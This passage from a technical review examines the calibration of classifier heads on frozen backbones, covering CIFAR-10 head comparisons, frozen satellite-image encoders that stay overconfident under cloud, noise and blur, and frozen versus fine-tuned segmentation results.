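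Before temperature scaling, the letter rows look very well calibrated, while LoRA with the basic data is worse than the untrained model. After scaling, the letter rows are hardly better than the untrained model, and LoRA is clearly the best. Chen and colleagues conclude that training the rows mainly corrects the scale of the logits. Temperature scaling doubled the ECE of the rows trained on the basic data. Chen and colleagues had fitted the temperature on a different set of questions, so the best scale evidently varies between sources, and the low figure of 3.1% may not hold for other questions either.

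The comparison favored the letter rows, because Chen and colleagues tried 120 settings for them but used a fixed recipe for LoRA. Accuracy on the validation questions levelled off near 72.8% whatever the setting, which they attribute to the frozen features. They caution that they tested only one model and a linear head, not a small nonlinear network, and they call the results exploratory because they ran this comparison after the planned analyses. The spoken-digit results are a reason to take the caution about linear heads seriously, since TabPFN extracted much more from frozen features than a linear layer did.

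Freezing the feature extractor may also reduce accuracy less in larger models. In a separate study with an earlier training recipe, LoRA raised accuracy by 15.8 points in a model with 0.8 billion parameters, 5.9 points in one with 9 billion and 2.3 points in one with 27 billion. Each figure comes from a single run.

### Different heads on one CIFAR-10 backbone

*Complex-Valued Unitary Representations as Classification Heads for Improved Uncertainty Quantification* compares heads on 64 cached features per image from one frozen CIFAR-10 network.

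The proposed heads turn the features into a vector of 64 complex numbers, scale it to length 1, and apply a learned rotation. One version then passes their magnitudes through an ordinary softmax layer. Another uses the Born rule from quantum mechanics, which makes each class's probability proportional to the squared overlap between the rotated vector and a learned vector for that class.

| Head | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | Brier score |
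|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layer with softmax | 91.3% | 3.6% | 0.287 | 0.132 |
| The same with temperature scaling | 91.3% | 5.2% | 0.355 | 0.139 |
| Larger softmax head | 91.3% | 5.1% | 0.346 | 0.139 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 91.3% | 4.8% | 0.325 | 0.137 |
| Complex numbers, rotation, softmax | 91.1% | 1.5% | 0.280 | 0.131 |
| Complex numbers, softmax, no rotation | 91.3% | 5.3% | 0.359 | 0.140 |
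| Complex numbers, rotation, Born rule | 90.9% | 8.2% | 0.349 | 0.148 |
| Dirichlet (evidential) | 9.6% | 0.4% | 2.303 | 0.900 |

Among the heads other than the Dirichlet head, accuracy varies by only 0.4 points, while ECE ranges from 1.5% to 8.2%. With fixed features, the choice of head has little effect on accuracy in this experiment but a large effect on calibration. The differences in NLL and Brier score are smaller. The best head's NLL is only 0.007 below that of the plain linear layer, which has about one twenty-fifth as many parameters.

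The paper attributes its low ECE to the rotation, because removing the rotation raised the ECE from 1.5% to 5.3%. But the learned linear map before the rotation could absorb it without changing any output. If the versions with and without the rotation both scale the vector to length 1, they can represent the same functions, and the difference in ECE must come from how training proceeded. Fixing the length prevents long feature vectors from inflating the logits, but training can still inflate them by enlarging the weights of the softmax layer.

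The temperature-scaling result is also doubtful. A temperature of 1 would leave the linear layer unchanged, so a well-fitted temperature should not raise the NLL from 0.287 to 0.355. The temperature may have been fitted on images that the backbone had already learned, where the network makes few mistakes and the best temperature is too low for new images. The claim that the best head is 3.5 times better calibrated than temperature scaling is therefore poorly supported. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the range in ECE would remain if every head had a properly fitted temperature.

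The Dirichlet head failed completely, yet it has the lowest ECE in the table. Its NLL of $\ln 10$ and Brier score of 0.9 are what a model gets by giving each of the ten classes a probability of 0.1. Such a model has a low ECE because it is right about 10% of the time with 10% confidence. The paper suggests that the Dirichlet parameters collapsed under cross-entropy training. Other Dirichlet heads have trained successfully on frozen features, so this failure is evidence about one training set-up, not about the design.

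About 50 people had labelled each test image, and the Born-rule head came closest to the spread of their answers, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.336 compared with 0.404 for the linear layer. However, it had the worst calibration of all the working heads, as measured by ECE. It was also worse at detecting unfamiliar images, with an AUROC of 85.3 on SVHN, compared with 88.1 for the linear layer and 88.8 for dropout.

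Only two heads in this table output more than a single probability vector. The Dirichlet head gives a distribution over such vectors, but it did not work. The dropout head gives several vectors, but the detection test used only its maximum class probability. The linear probes, the fine-tuned networks and the answer-letter rows each give one vector. TabPFN also gives one vector, which approximates an average over many labelling rules, but it doesn't output how much their predictions differ.

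These comparisons are therefore indirect evidence about heads that output a distribution. The accuracy and feature-distortion results should carry over, because they concern the features that any head receives. The calibration results apply at most to the mean of the predicted distribution. They do not show whether freezing the backbone makes the spread more or less useful. Its usefulness may change, since the density head lost 10 AUROC points with frozen features.

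## Frozen satellite-image encoders when the input degrades

Clouds, sensor noise and motion blur can degrade a satellite image without changing what is on the ground. A frozen backbone (also called an encoder) then gives its head features unlike those the head was trained on, and the head's confidence should fall along with its accuracy. In *Beyond Accuracy* (August 2026), Lehmann and colleagues tested whether it does on 16 frozen backbones. Confidence stayed far too high, especially for backbones pretrained on satellite images, and three common fixes did not solve the problem. They fine-tuned none of the backbones, so their results don't show whether freezing causes the overconfidence.

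### Training the heads

Of the 16 backbones, eight were pretrained on satellite or aerial images, seven on ordinary photos, and one was a baseline of untrained convolutional filters. The four classification datasets have 10 to 45 classes of land use or scenery and 2,600 to 24,800 training images. Five more datasets are for segmentation, in which the head labels every pixel.

For classification, the head is a linear layer with softmax, and a penalty on large weights limits overfitting. Lehmann and colleagues chose the penalty's strength for accuracy and never adjusted it for calibration, so that the results would reflect the backbone and head instead of the tuning. But the penalty still affects confidence, because larger weights make predictions more confident.

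The best penalty also varies between backbones. In *geo-eval-harness*, Lehmann, Robinson and colleagues (2026) found that it was typically about 400 times weaker for a satellite-trained version of DINOv3 than for one trained on ordinary photos. Tuning for accuracy could therefore make some heads more confident than others for reasons unrelated to satellite pretraining. Temperature scaling on clean images should remove most of any such difference, and the gap between the two groups remained after scaling, as described below.

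### Accuracy and calibration on degraded images

The researchers simulated each kind of damage at five grades of severity. Cloud covered about 20% of the pixels at grade 1 and the whole image at grade 5, and blur spread over 3 to 21 pixels. The table shows results averaged over the four classification datasets.

| Images | Accuracy, all 16 backbones | ECE, satellite-pretrained | ECE, general |
|---|---|---|---|
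| Clean | 84% | 3.4% | 3.8% |
| Cloud, grade 3 | 34% | 40% | 24% |
| Cloud, grade 5 | 15% | 56% | 39% |
| Sensor noise, grade 3 | 15% | 69% | 43% |
| Sensor noise, grade 5 | 8% | 74% | 55% |
| Motion blur, grade 3 | 66% | 17% | 7% |
| Motion blur, grade 5 | 47% | 33% | 19% |

Nearly all the error was overconfidence. Under the most severe cloud, the 16 heads were right 15% of the time, but their average confidence was roughly 65%.

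Two of the datasets include infrared and other bands, and each backbone used whichever bands gave it the best accuracy. The other two contain only colour images, so every backbone received the same input. On these two, the gap between satellite-pretrained and general backbones was at least as large. Their respective ECEs were 2.3% and 2.4% on clean images, 44% and 25% under grade 3 cloud, and 60% and 39% under grade 5.

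Calibration on clean images barely predicted calibration under cloud. Only about 54% of backbone pairs kept the same ECE order between clean images and grade 3 cloud, where chance would give 50%. For accuracy, about 70% did. Swin-Tiny, a small general backbone, had the highest ECE on clean images (6.4%) and the lowest under grade 3 cloud (9%). With only 16 backbones, these percentages are imprecise, but the rankings also became less stable as noise and blur became more severe.

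Shrinking the training set had a similar effect. When heads were trained on 1% of the data instead of 75%, about 88% of pairs kept their order for accuracy, but only 64% did for ECE. Calibration was worst with the least data, which is when people most often use a pretrained backbone.

The segmentation tests used only noise and blur, not clouds, because clouds are the segmentation target in one of the datasets. Severe blur multiplied the expected calibration error (ECE) by 4.8 for satellite-pretrained backbones and by 3.5 for general ones. Severe noise multiplied it by 8.3 and 7.3, respectively. Segmentation quality fell by similar amounts in both groups.

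### Why the heads stayed confident

To see how far the features moved, the researchers compared clean and corrupted versions of the same images using centred kernel alignment, or CKA. With the clean features as the rows of $X$, the corrupted ones as the rows of $Y$, and the mean of every column subtracted,

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA is 1 if the images keep their positions relative to one another, and close to 0 if the two arrangements are unrelated.

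In layers near the output, CKA averaged 0.82 for satellite-pretrained backbones and 0.61 for those trained on ordinary photos. From the mildest to the most severe degradation, it fell from 0.93 to 0.71 for the satellite-pretrained backbones and from 0.83 to 0.40 for the others. Yet the satellite-pretrained backbones lost at least as much accuracy. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that their features barely change when the image degrades, so the head never receives the change in input that would lower its confidence.

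Other measurements fit this account. The correlation between how far an image's features moved and the head's confidence was −0.07 for satellite-pretrained backbones and −0.17 for the others, so the two were weakly related in both groups and almost unrelated in the first. With satellite-pretrained backbones, about 14% of test images had features that moved more than the median distance and were misclassified with over 90% confidence, compared with 6% for the others.

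This account is incomplete, because the unchanged head would have kept giving the right answers if the features had not changed. The features must have changed in a way that affects the head's output without lowering CKA much. CKA does not detect some large changes. For example, it subtracts the mean, so a shift shared by all images does not affect it.

Suppose three photos of fields have a single feature with values 1, 2 and 3, and the head computes the logit for "forest" as that feature minus 6, which gives a probability below 5% for all three. If cloud adds 10 to every value, CKA between the clean and cloudy features is still exactly 1, but the head now assigns "forest" a probability above 99% for every field. A shared shift like this would explain confident errors just as well as features that barely change under cloud. It would also be easier to fix, because a density head could detect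 that the features had left their usual region, which it could not do after feature collapse.

The evidence is also only correlational. Panopticon, a satellite-pretrained backbone, had a high CKA of 0.79 but the fewest confident errors of this kind, at 3%. The two groups differ in architecture, size and training recipe as well as in training images. Training on ordinary photos often includes blurred and recoloured copies, while many satellite models are trained mostly on crops and flips, which might explain part of the gap. A lack of cloudy training images cannot fully explain the gap, because it also appeared under noise and blur.

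### Three attempted repairs

Temperature scaling made almost no difference under cloud. The temperature was fitted on 400 clean images, where the heads were already close to calibrated, so the fit gave no information about how much to soften predictions on cloudy images. At grade 3, scaling changed ECE from 40.0% to 40.3% for satellite-pretrained backbones and from 24.1% to 25.1% for general ones.

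For Swin-Tiny, the correction raised ECE at grade 3 by 6.9 points, probably because the head had been underconfident on clean images and correcting this raised its confidence everywhere. That underconfidence had apparently kept it well calibrated under cloud.

The second repair averaged five linear heads trained from different random starts. This lowered ECE by about 2 points on average at grade 3 and 3 points at grade 5, with most of the grade 5 gain coming from three satellite-pretrained backbones. For Prithvi, another satellite model, the ensemble lowered ECE at grade 3 but raised it by 2.7 points at grade 5. The five heads' predictions should differ little, because they all use the same features and a linear head with a weight penalty has a single best solution. The ensemble members also used a different optimiser from the original head, so averaging may not explain all of the improvement.

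A Gaussian-process head had a larger effect, roughly halving ECE under severe cloud at similar accuracy, but its ECE on clean images was 10.8%, compared with 3.6% for the linear head. Lower confidence can explain both results. Suppose an ordinary head has a mean confidence of 84% on clean images, equal to its accuracy, and 65% under the severest cloud, where its accuracy is 15%. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0 and 50 points. A more cautious head with the same accuracy but mean confidences of 73% and 40% would be underconfident by 11 points on clean images and overconfident by only 25 points under the severest cloud.

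Using the averages above, the Gaussian-process head has the smaller overall calibration error only if more than about a fifth of the images are severely cloudy. It is unclear how much the head responds to cloud in particular. A good control would be a linear head with its temperature raised until its clean ECE reached 10.8%, but the study does not include one.

The head was also difficult to train. The first version, based on distances between features, gave unstable results for several backbones, so the researchers switched to a linear kernel. This makes the Gaussian process equivalent to a linear layer with a Gaussian distribution over its weights. The final version is therefore closer to the last-layer methods described earlier than to DUE.

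### Letting the model abstain

An overconfident model can still be useful if its least confident answers are the ones most likely to be wrong, because a person can check those. When Lehmann and colleagues discarded the least confident 10% of predictions, the gain in accuracy fell to zero as the images became more degraded. For a few backbones, accuracy was slightly lower on the remaining images than on the full set.

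Low accuracy limits how much discarding predictions can help. At 15% accuracy, discarding a tenth of the predictions can raise accuracy to at most 16.7%, even if every discarded prediction was wrong. The researchers therefore also averaged the error rate over every possible share of discarded predictions and subtracted the average for a perfect ranking. On this measure, a perfect ranking scores 0 and random discarding at accuracy $a$ scores $-a \ln a$.

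| Images | Ranking by confidence | Random ranking (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.038 | 0.15 |
| Cloud, grade 3 | 0.187 | 0.37 |
| Cloud, grade 5 | 0.201 | 0.28 |

Under cloud, confidence still ranked the answers somewhat better than chance, but it was much less useful. Five in six answers were wrong, so even with a perfect ranking, abstaining on a modest share of images could not have made the system reliable.

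The image or its features may provide a better signal for when to abstain. *SHRUG-FM* (2025), which maps floods, landslides and burned land, combines the model's uncertainty with signs that the input or its features are unusual. Its failure rate on the remaining images fell as it rejected more.

### What fine-tuning might change

Fine-tuning could change how the features respond to cloud, or it could make the overconfidence worse. The closest evidence is about accuracy. In *EarthShift*, Doerksen and Kerner (2026) tested eight satellite models on 11 tasks with real changes of place, time, scale, sensor or data source. Performance was about 20% worse on the changed data whichever fine-tuning strategy they used, but calibration may not follow the same pattern.

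*Now We Know?* (Schindlegger, Bounegta and colleagues, July 2026) compares two satellite models, TerraMind and THOR, and includes both frozen and fine-tuned backbones. It measures segmentation quality by mean intersection over union, which divides the overlap between the predicted and true areas of each class by their combined area. Each figure is a percentage and shows the best result among the settings tried.

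| Task | TerraMind, frozen | TerraMind, fine-tuned | THOR, frozen | THOR, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floods | 90.4 | 91.0 | 90.7 | 90.4 |
| Burned land | 82.8 | 89.1 | 83.7 | 86.5 |
| Mines and cocoa farms | 81.3 | 81.7 | 82.0 | 82.1 |
| Sea ice | 50.4 | 66.8 | 64.2 | 87.3 |

Fine-tuning usually helped, but on two tasks the difference was under one point, too small to trust from a single run. The exceptions depended partly on patch size. Both models cut an image into square patches and turn each into one vector, and THOR can use patches of different widths. These are its results on sea ice with a large segmentation head.

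| Patch width | Frozen | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| 4 pixels | 64.2 | 87.3 |
| 8 pixels | 61.8 | 83.3 |
| 16 pixels | 61.9 | 56.9 |
| 32 pixels | 58.1 | 54.0 |

Schindlegger and colleagues suggest that coarse patches give the backbone too little spatial detail to adapt to, so fine-tuning damages its features. This is doubtful because their fine-tuned model reached 73.0 with 16-pixel patches and a simple linear head, well above both figures for the large head, so the large head may have been the problem. The sea-ice data are also unreliable, because validation and test results diverged and they used validation loss to choose which version of each model to test.

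Freezing also did well on some small training sets. With 13 to 126 flood images, frozen TerraMind scored 0.3 to 1.6 points higher than fine-tuned TerraMind, averaged over three random subsets at each size. On burned land, fine-tuning scored higher at every size, and its lead grew from 0.4 points with 25 images to 4.7 with 262.

*Auditing GeoFM Evaluation for Field-Extent Segmentation* (Pant, 2026) compared frozen and fine-tuned backbones more carefully, on the single task of marking which pixels lie inside farm fields. It tested Prithvi and TerraMind in six countries, with the same head on the frozen and fine-tuned versions and ten runs of each version per country. In 9 of the 12 backbone-country combinations, the two versions' AUROC for separating field from non-field pixels differed by less than 2 points, with the whole confidence interval inside that margin.

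Kenya was the clear exception. It had only 155 training images, fields covered about 0.1% of the pixels, and fine-tuning beat freezing the backbone by 10 to 12 points. Prithvi's AUROC was 65.3 with a frozen backbone and 77.1 with fine-tuning. But a linear probe on the same frozen features reached 76.6, so the features contained most of the information the task needed. The larger head probably did worse because it had 2.75 million parameters to fit on very few examples of fields.

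When Pant trained in one country and tested in another, the frozen versions of both models did better on average than the fine-tuned ones, but only with Kenya left out, which was an exploratory choice. Kumar and colleagues found something similar on shifted photos. Pant's comparison used AUROC, which does not measure calibration, so it does not show which version would be more overconfident in a new country.
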